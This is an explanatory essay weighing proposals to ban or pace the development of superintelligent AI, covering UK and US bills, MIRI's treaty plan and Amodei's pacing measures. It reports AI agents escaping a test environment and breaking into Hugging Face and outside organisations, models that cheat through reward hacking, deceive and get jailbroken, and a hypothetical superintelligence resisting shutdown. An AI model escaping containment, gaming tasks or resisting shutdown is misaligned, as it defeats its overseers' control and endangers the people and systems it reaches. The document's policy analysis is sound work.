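# An international ban on superintelligent AI: whether the goal is coherent, and who would back it

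## What a ban on superintelligence means and how it reached legislatures

A ban on superintelligence would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying AI systems far more capable than people at most kinds of mental work. Its supporters want the ban in national law and in a treaty. Their petition appeared in October 2025, and in September 2026 members of the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills. Neither bill has its government's support.

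### Superintelligence, training and self-improvement

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, such as writing software, doing science, planning and persuading. Definitions vary slightly, even within one campaign. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 petition, *Statement on Superintelligence*, refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The wording in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is "most" instead. A system that beat everyone at research and programming but handled a tense negotiation badly would meet the press release's wording but arguably not the preamble's.

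Most observers regard superintelligence as still to come. In the autumn of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* judged the newest models nowhere near it. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just suggested that the company's Astra model might count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks.

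A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the model data, measure its errors and adjust the numbers, for weeks or months. Compute is the computing power this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication, and the totals for the largest runs have more than 25 digits. Compute interests lawmakers because developers can estimate it before a run begins, whereas they discover many of a model's abilities only through testing.

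Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), uses a stricter definition, in which AI builds better models with no human involvement. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. But Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace, as International Business Times UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). RSI makes a ban harder to draft because a company could begin with a lawful system and finish, several rounds later, with an unlawful one, and there might be no single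 step at which its staff plainly chose to build superintelligence.

### Five proposals that people confuse

Proposals for a "ban", a "pause" and a "slowdown" differ in what they would stop and for how long, though news reports often use the words interchangeably.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Never, unless lawmakers repeal it |
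| Ban until conditions are met | Development of superintelligence | When the stated conditions hold |
| Pause | Development of advanced AI in general, superintelligent or not | On a date, or when new rules are ready |
| Pacing | Nothing outright; it slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up | No set end |
| Ordinary safety regulation | Particular systems or practices that a regulator finds unsafe | No set end; it is standing law |

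One bill can combine a ban, a pause and ordinary regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who wrote the American bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, called for "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence" in a post quoted by Axios. The ban would forbid a kind of system that, by most accounts, nobody has built. The pause would halt work that companies are doing now, so it is the part that would affect a company like OpenAI immediately. The bill would also introduce ordinary regulation through a new federal department.

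The petition of October 2025 calls for a ban until conditions are met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of its best-known signatories, said in Hardin's release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits the petition's safety condition, which resembles the rule that a company may not sell a medicine until trials have shown that it is safe. Unlike drug law, the petition also requires public consent, so a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe would stay illegal if the public did not want it.

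A pause is a blunter measure than a ban on superintelligence. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Because the limit was an existing model and the duration was set in months, nobody had to decide what superintelligence is.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favours the word "pacing". His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed measures to manage the speed of frontier AI development, along with risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to International Business Times UK. Only the measures on speed are pacing, and the rest are ordinary safety regulation.

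Ordinary regulation can include strong powers without banning superintelligence. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee recommended that Parliament create a regulator able to pause high-risk training and to delay or prohibit a model's deployment (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The regulator would judge systems one at a time, and a superintelligent system that satisfied it would be legal. Burnham's position is even further from a ban. He wants governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), which would allow superintelligence if someone could control it.

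### "Super Intelligence" as an official name for AI

American government documents now use a nearly identical term for something else. On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), explained that for now the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in federal statute. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, so it includes a service that suggests films.

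A "Super Intelligence" accord, dialogue or task force is therefore about AI in general. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on the day of the order, covers internal controls and audits at companies that train advanced models. It is voluntary and is not a ban. When Trump declared in November that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (RadarOnline, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026), he was urging states to welcome the AI industry and its data centers, though out of context the remark could be mistaken for a reply to Sanders.

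The official meaning may still change. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence", but Arnold & Porter pointed out that only Congress can enact one.

### From open letter to bill

Laboratories ignored the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Some people who also feared AI had thought the proposal too weak from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, declined to sign and wrote in TIME that the letter was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He was worried about what happens once AI becomes smarter than people, which a six-month halt would do little to address.

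The Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, is one sentence long. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would remain until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it.

The signatories drew as much attention as the text. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed. The Future of Life Institute has counted at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel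 petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The institute released an opinion poll with the statement. In it, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited the poll to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support this claim, because the 95% includes everyone who did not endorse unregulated development, and many of them may have wanted only ordinary rules. Only the 64% figure measures support for a ban, and that support is for a conditional ban.

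Campaigning then split between the ban itself and broader aims. Andrea Miotti, who leads the non-profit ControlAI, argued for prohibition in TIME's *THE AI BAN WE NEED* (2025), and his organisation later drafted the British bill. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute opened a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI safety rules, an aim that many opponents of a ban could share.

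In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three outside organisations, after what Mondaq (2026) described as a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner about internet access.

Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced his legislation on 3 September. His office's notice, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming", and he and Casar introduced it on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

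The same month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's draft in London as a private member's bill, which comes from an individual legislator rather than the government. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons set the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Such bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* treats them mainly as a way to press ministers.

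Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The next day Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. Voters in many places had rejected AI data centers on the same ballot. Tom's Hardware, in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, traced that opposition largely to electricity bills and noise, so it is poor evidence that voters want to ban superintelligence.

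### Four tests of a coherent ban

A goal is coherent if a legislature could write it as a law and people could tell whether they were obeying it. Whether a ban on superintelligence meets that test depends on the answers to four questions.

A ban on developing superintelligence has to apply while the system is still a plan or a half-finished training run, so officials would have to recognize it before it exists. The British bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do to national security, which officials would have to predict. Yudkowsky, who wanted much stronger measures than a pause, conceded in TIME that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when". That could be a reason to stop early, or a reason to doubt that a law can identify its target at all. The usual workaround is to restrict precursors, meaning capabilities, resources or research aims that seem to lead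 to superintelligence.

Most signatories of the 2025 statement say they want AI for medicine and science, so a law that restricts precursors to superintelligence must leave those uses legal. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, gives the law a definite number. But a useful scientific model may need a training run above the threshold, and better methods may produce a dangerous model below it. A ban's scope also depends on its wording. In early September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The same clause in the bill as introduced, twenty days later, covers only systems that exceed it, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

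Outsiders can check compliance with a ban only if they can observe some difference between those who obey and those who do not. Large training runs need large data centers, which are hard to hide, but a better algorithm can be stored on a laptop. Whether governments would admit inspectors is a separate question of feasibility.

A permanent ban is clear about how long it lasts, but the 2025 statement is vaguer. It sets two conditions for ending the ban, scientific consensus and public buy-in, without naming anyone to judge whether they have been met. Scientists could disagree for decades about whether they had reached a consensus, and the statement doesn't specify which country's public has to agree.

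Passing all four tests would not make a ban a good idea or a popular one. Sanders's earlier bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. It does well on every test because anyone can recognize a data center from its plans, existing ones could keep running, an inspector can see a building site, and the moratorium has a stated end. Someone could accept all this and still think the moratorium would do more harm than good. In the October 2025 poll, by contrast, 64% of Americans favoured holding back a technology that its opponents had not yet defined in law.

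## The case for prohibition, and when a ban would end

Most campaigners for a ban argue that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to keep it under human control. If control failed, they say, the harm would reach every country, including the one whose company built the system, so no government gains by letting the work go on. Slowing the work would only delay the danger. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues almost exactly this, as do researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, and Sanders and Casar each use parts of the argument. But they want bans of quite different lengths, and the shared premises support some of those lengths better than others.

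### From the companies' aims to a worldwide ban

The companies' aims are the easiest part to establish. In June 2026 Miotti, writing in the online magazine Persuasion, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the firm as above all "a superintelligence research company". Meta has a division called Superintelligence Labs, and its head, Alexandr Wang, announced in November that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in the same article, however, sees no risk of superintelligence coming. If she is right, a law against superintelligence would forbid something nobody could do, but its restrictions on precursors would still burden real laboratories.

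Supporters of a ban expect superintelligence soon. ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, says it could arrive before 2030. Forecasts like this make a ban urgent if the other premises hold, but they are not evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous.

In MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) trace the problem of control to how developers make these systems. Engineers cannot give a model a goal by editing its hundreds of billions of numbers by hand, and no one can say with confidence how a model will act in situations unlike its training. Miotti cites Amodei's estimate that people understand about 3% of what happens inside AI models. As a result, users can still word requests to get around a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and models cheat at tasks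 by finding shortcuts that nobody intended ("reward hacking"), although developers try to stop both.

Sanders and Casar rely more on the OpenAI break-out of July 2026. According to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took part and sent one another tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the break-out.

All this is good evidence that present methods of control are unreliable. The argument that AI could cause human extinction also depends on a claim about what a far more capable system would do if its aims were slightly wrong. Scher and colleagues say the system might kill people to prevent them from building rival AIs, or destroy them as a side effect of pursuing some goal that took no account of human survival. They acknowledge that they do not try to prove alignment is too hard to solve in time, but argue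 that what they call general intuitions are enough to justify the policy. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, cites a December 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute warned of an irreversible loss of control. But the institute was describing a worst case, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously but little evidence of how likely it is.

Campaigners want a treaty as well as national laws because they believe a failure anywhere would harm everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Miotti adds that a technical solution would not be enough, because even if one scientist found a way to control superintelligence, a less careful company could go ahead without it. To illustrate what AI can already do to a state's defences, he quotes General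 Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, who said that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Miotti does not claim that Mythos was acting against its operators' wishes, so the example shows how powerful these systems are but not whether people can control them.

The campaigners differ on whether any state could gain from superintelligence. Miotti writes that no country has an interest in anyone building it, itself included. Hunt grants that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from it, but argues that they would risk losing control of their own weapons. In a seminar talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) contrasted it with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would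 kill its owner too. That is true, but a government might hope that its own system would be aligned.

Some supporters of a ban also argue that slowing down is useless. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that a slower path would "do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Sanders made the same point when he introduced his bill, saying in the release carried by Orlando Advocate that a driver racing towards a cliff hits the brakes. Scher had used a similar analogy a year earlier, but his driver is in fog and knows the cliff is getting closer without being able to see the edge, so any plan to stop at the last moment is reckless. Scher's argument is better than Sanders's because it explains why people should stop now, while the systems still seem manageable.

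But "nothing" is too strong. Scher and colleagues accept that even a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk, because researchers could use the time. If so, slower development could reduce it too, which is what Amodei hopes pacing will do. Miotti is right only if researchers would not find a way to control superintelligence in the extra time.

### If control is uncertain rather than impossible

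Most of the argument depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If nobody ever could, no state could profit from one, slowing down would only delay the disaster, and the ban should be permanent. The evidence shows only that nobody has a reliable way to control one now.

If a method of controlling superintelligence might exist, the claim that no state would gain from building it is much weaker. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a person or group with an aligned superintelligence could have unrivalled economic, military and technological power. A government that thought it had a 90% chance of keeping control might consider that power worth the risk, especially if it expected a rival to build the system anyway, since it would then face the danger either way. Campaigners can reply that no government has the right to take a one-in-ten risk with everybody's lives. That is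 a strong moral argument, but it doesn't address Miotti's claim about governments' interests.

There is a case for prohibition even if disaster is uncertain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, told the AP that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as the Los Angeles Times reported. His argument depends on the damage being permanent. People have made cars and aircraft safer by studying crashes, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody to study it. This case for a ban therefore rests on the lack of a reliable method of control and the impossibility of recovering from a failure. It supports a ban that lasts until someone finds a reliable method of control.

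Some campaigners avoid the uncertainty over whether superintelligence could be controlled by defining it as uncontrollable. In September Miotti described it as swarms of autonomous AI systems "which no human can control", and the actor Stephen Fry, in Hardin's release, said that "by definition" it would be a power beyond human understanding or control. This definition also changes what the ban covers. A company could build something better than people at everything and claim that it was controllable and therefore legal. Officials would then have to decide whether to believe the company, which is the question the definition was supposed to settle.

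The Future of Life Institute has another argument, which would apply even to a perfectly obedient system. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complains in Hardin's release that the developers have never asked humanity whether it wants superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also list dangers that an obedient system could make worse, including mass unemployment, concentration of power and deliberate misuse, and suggest that these might lead people who are not worried about misalignment to support a halt. They might, but weaker AI could also cause all of these harms, so someone who cared mainly about jobs or surveillance would have as much reason to want ordinary regulation.

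### What the experts' probabilities can support

Campaigners often quote estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Hinton's figure below comes from Common Dreams, and Scher and colleagues collected the others.

| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Researchers at leading AI conferences | 2023 | 38% of those surveyed gave at least 10% | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task |
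| Dario Amodei | By September 2025 | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported in November 2026 | 10–20% | AI wiping out humanity |

The figures are similar but describe different events. A catastrophe for civilization could leave billions of people alive. Survey respondents judged the outcome assuming that AI surpasses people at everything, so anyone who doubted this would happen should give a lower figure for the overall risk. None of the estimates, as quoted, has a deadline. Two date from 2023, so they don't reflect anything AI systems have done since.

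These estimates are also personal judgements, because nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate, as an engineer can for a type of valve. Agreement between Hinton and Bengio is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, since they have worked in the same field for decades and know the same arguments. People with similar access to the facts can also disagree a great deal. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill, told the AP that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" on the present path, a far higher estimate than Hinton's.

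The numbers show that some people inside the industry also fear catastrophe. Amodei runs one of the companies concerned, and if he thinks the chance is at least 10%, a legislator can reasonably ask him to explain why he should be allowed to continue. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance is enough to justify a ban. They point out that governments already impose strict safeguards against dangers hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people, and they give the nuclear industry as an example. The comparison strongly supports strict safeguards, but it is less clear that it supports a ban, since most governments with a nuclear industry license reactors rather than forbid them. Scher and colleagues admit that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they think it uniquely dangerous.

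To choose between policies, a legislator needs to know how much each one would change the risk, and none of the experts was estimating that. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if companies build superintelligence now, and that twenty years of safety research under a ban would lower it to 2%. The ban would then reduce the risk by eight percentage points, less any chance that somebody built the system in secret. If the research achieved nothing, the risk would still be 10% when the ban ended. The world would have gained twenty years, which would be valuable to the people who lived through them, but Miotti makes the same point about slowing down. His objection applies to any ban that ends on a fixed date. A ban avoids it only by being permanent or by continuing until superintelligence has become safer to build.

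### What would bring a ban to an end

The main proposals handle this differently.

| Restriction | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement's ban on superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public buy-in | Nobody named |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Nothing; it is permanent | A later Congress could repeal it |
| Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI | A fully staffed federal department and safety rules in force | In practice, whoever staffs the department and writes the rules |
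| MIRI's international halt | A record of success in alignment research, expert consensus, controls on misuse and a monitored global project, among other possible conditions | Probably an executive council, at first the United States and China |

Sanders and Casar's permanent ban goes further than the reasons they give for it. When he announced the bill, Sanders said that he wanted to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". The ban would remain even if researchers learned to control a superintelligence. Some supporters may prefer this because Congress would have to vote openly to repeal the law, whereas a panel of experts could declare a consensus with very little public argument. A permanent ban also avoids having to decide when scientists agree.

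The bill would also have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the summary by Sanders and Casar. This makes sense for a system officials discovered early, perhaps as files nobody had yet run. If the sponsors are right about the danger, officials probably could not destroy one that was already running and resisted being shut down.

The conditions for ending the bill's pause are administrative. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Both conditions are easy to check, but neither depends on how dangerous AI has become. The department could end the pause within months by quickly issuing weak rules. A president who disliked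 the department could leave posts empty, which would prolong the pause even if he opposed it.

MIRI's agreement is meant to prevent "premature" development, so MIRI accepts that there could be a right time, though it thinks that may be decades away. Its possible conditions for ending the halt include several years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. MIRI also suggests a globally monitored development project, so companies might not be free to resume competing when the halt ends. Hunt, who supports the October 2025 statement, wants a moratorium "for the foreseeable future" and proposes no conditions of his own for ending it.

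A ban could also end because it stopped working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. A system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would then take less than 2 × 10²¹, too little to need approval under MIRI's own rules. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as large training runs. They also foresee that leaders might come to doubt that the agreement was holding, and would then have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

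### Who would certify a consensus

Establishing "broad scientific consensus" would require a procedure, and the 2023 survey shows why one would be hard to design. If 38% of the researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, 62% put it lower, and a government that wanted to go ahead could call that a clear majority. Scher and colleagues, who find a 10% risk intolerable, would see a warning from more than a third of the field. An official procedure would therefore have to set the highest acceptable risk and the share of experts who must believe the real risk is below it, but the statement gives neither number.

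Someone would also have to choose the experts. Researchers at the AI companies know the strongest models best, but many of them would profit if the ban ended. Academics have less at stake but may never have worked on such models. The signatories also do not seem to agree on the standard. Russell asks for "adequate safety measures". Bengio, in Hardin's release, wants systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. Bengio's standard would be very hard to meet, because an AI that can design a medicine can probably help somebody design a poison. A committee that applied it literally might never approve anything powerful enough to be useful.

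MIRI's proposed track record is easier to check, because it refers to problems that people can observe, such as jailbreaks. If outsiders spent several years failing to get round a released safeguard, most experts would probably accept that the problem was solved. The final decision would still be political, because the agreement would put the American and Chinese governments in charge at first, and each would have military and commercial reasons to want the halt to end early or late. A country that had fallen behind, for instance, might find the evidence of safety unconvincing for longer than the leader did.

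A government could test public buy-in with a referendum, but voters cannot inspect a model's safety for themselves and would have to rely on experts. If the scientific verdict were disputed, it would also be unclear whether the condition of public buy-in had been met.

### Whether safety research can advance under a ban

A more basic objection is that nobody can show that a superintelligence is safe without having one to test. A ban that lasts until someone has shown this would therefore be permanent, even if its text sets conditions for ending it. Drug trials can begin with a few volunteers, but by the campaigners' own account superintelligence could not be tested this way, because a single failure might kill everyone.

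Supporters reply that researchers have plenty of work to do on existing models. Scher and colleagues call jailbreaks and reward hacking "far easier" problems than aligning a superintelligence, and developers have solved neither. If a method cannot stop a current model from cheating on a programming task, nobody should trust it with a much cleverer one, and researchers can test such methods without building anything new.

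The reply is only partly right, because existing models can show that a method fails but cannot prove that it will keep working on stronger ones. A weak model may behave well partly because it could not get away with behaving badly. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when people could not recover from a mistake, so even a long record of success on today's models would not show that those problems had been solved. They seem to recognize this in suggesting a monitored global project, which would presumably build somewhat stronger systems, test them and stop if anything went wrong. In that case, the experts who ended the ban would be certifying only that the next step was reasonable, since nobody could yet certify the finished superintelligence.

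How large the gap is depends on whether safety methods transfer from weaker models to stronger ones. Researchers can partly measure this by developing a method on one model and trying it on a more capable one that already exists, but they cannot measure transfer to superintelligence before it exists. The OpenAI break-out of July 2026 was a failure to contain and monitor a group of agents, and it does not show how a method that had worked on an older model performed on a newer one. A supporter of a ban can cite the break-out as evidence that developers have urgent safety problems to solve with the systems they have. An opponent can answer that nobody would have discovered this particular problem if OpenAI had not built agents capable of causing it.

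Opponents also hope that AI will do much of the alignment research, so a short pause might be enough. OpenAI had a team working towards this, which has since been disbanded, and Anthropic has made it a main aim of its alignment research. Scher and colleagues call the plan "an irresponsible gamble". They expect early human-level systems to be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones to be more dangerous to rely on. People would also need good reasons to trust the work of a system whose own alignment was in doubt. For these reasons, MIRI's agreement would stop development before anyone built an AI able to automate AI research.

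Existing models may still be able to help with alignment research. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed that he and the company's Claude model had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Common Dreams described the claim as unverified. If it holds up, models already trained could be useful research assistants, and MIRI's agreement would allow people to keep using them. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and alignment researchers have no comparable way to check a claim about how a future system will behave.

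The details of a ban would also determine how much safety research remained legal. Alignment researchers often fine-tune models, which means training a finished model further to change its behaviour. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the American bill's pause, and the bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, so researchers could apparently keep fine-tuning both. But they could not fine-tune the largest models, where evidence about transfer would be most valuable, unless Congress made an exception for safety work. MIRI's agreement would also restrict this research, because it would require medium-sized training runs to use approved methods and no novel ones. A researcher with a new way of training a model to be safe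 would have to try it on a small model or persuade the authorities to approve it first.

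## The case for slowing AI development without a ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares much of the campaigners' alarm but rejects their proposed ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

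Amodei wants companies to keep training models but to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, with outside evaluators checking that they do. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But researchers could study the same models while nobody trained new ones, so this argument alone doesn't favor pacing over a halt.

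### Why Amodei opposes a stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He was objecting to a halt to AI development in general. A law that prohibited only superintelligence would give up fewer of the benefits, so his point about benefits is a weaker objection to such a law.

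The worry about authoritarian states is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone and permanently, but a weaker one against a short pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that China could need longer to catch up than the six months Scher and colleagues estimated, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and buy training data more cheaply a few months after it first goes on sale. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it had no American work to follow. These estimates rest on limited evidence, but if they are roughly right, American companies can slow down without losing their lead, as Amodei says, and might also keep it through a temporary pause of the kind he rejects. He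 would protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centers abroad, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

A halt that China joined and obeyed would largely remove the objection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part, and suspects he would not. A person can reasonably give different answers about a pause by one country and a pause by all of them. The essayist Scott Alexander supports working for a global pause but opposes urging single companies or countries to stop alone, as thezvi explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

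Amodei's argument from the benefits of AI is partly personal. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a long halt would lead to many deaths. How many depends on how much of this work needs stronger models than today's. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that people could keep using existing models during a halt, and that these alone could transform medicine. Pacing would lead to fewer deaths than a long halt, but some patients would still die because a cure arrived a year late.

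Amodei's belief that people can build AI safely matters most, because the benefits are worth little if the system that provides them escapes control. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", although he had earlier put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25%. He gives good reasons why careful developers would run a lower risk than careless ones. Those reasons don't show that the risk would be small, and thezvi complains that Amodei asserts it would be without arguing for it.

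In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, defend a more cautious version of the view. They want the government to prepare now so that it can slow AI research later if the danger proves real. Preparing would do little harm if the fears turned out to be exaggerated, but officials would have to recognise the danger early enough to act.

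### How the five measures would work

Amodei wants Congress to write his measures into law. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break American antitrust law, because a court could treat the agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output. A company that slowed down alone could lose customers and researchers to its rivals.

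The law would start by requiring a company to assess the risks of a frontier model, including its alignment, monitoring and security, each time the company began to train the model or use it internally. The timing matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, which a rule limited to commercial releases would not have covered. However, an assessment made before training would involve some guesswork.

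Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would also test the models. If a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could use a defined administrative procedure to block its release, internal use or further training. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports this power. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he expects officials and companies to disagree about many decisions, because the science of risk assessment cannot yet settle them.

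Tests of a finished model reveal little about how a company behaves day to day, so Amodei would also place evaluators inside each company, much as regulators place supervisors inside some banks. The evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee and could check whether staff followed the safety practices the company described. Anthropic has already let evaluators in. Thezvi says the AI companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

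The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement (RSI). A company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei prefers this to an outright ban on self-improvement because companies have used AI for years in routine work such as filtering data. He considers "full RSI", with no human involvement, too dangerous for any company to attempt. The wait alone would not prevent full RSI, because the company could set the model to work on its successor afterward unless another measure stopped it.

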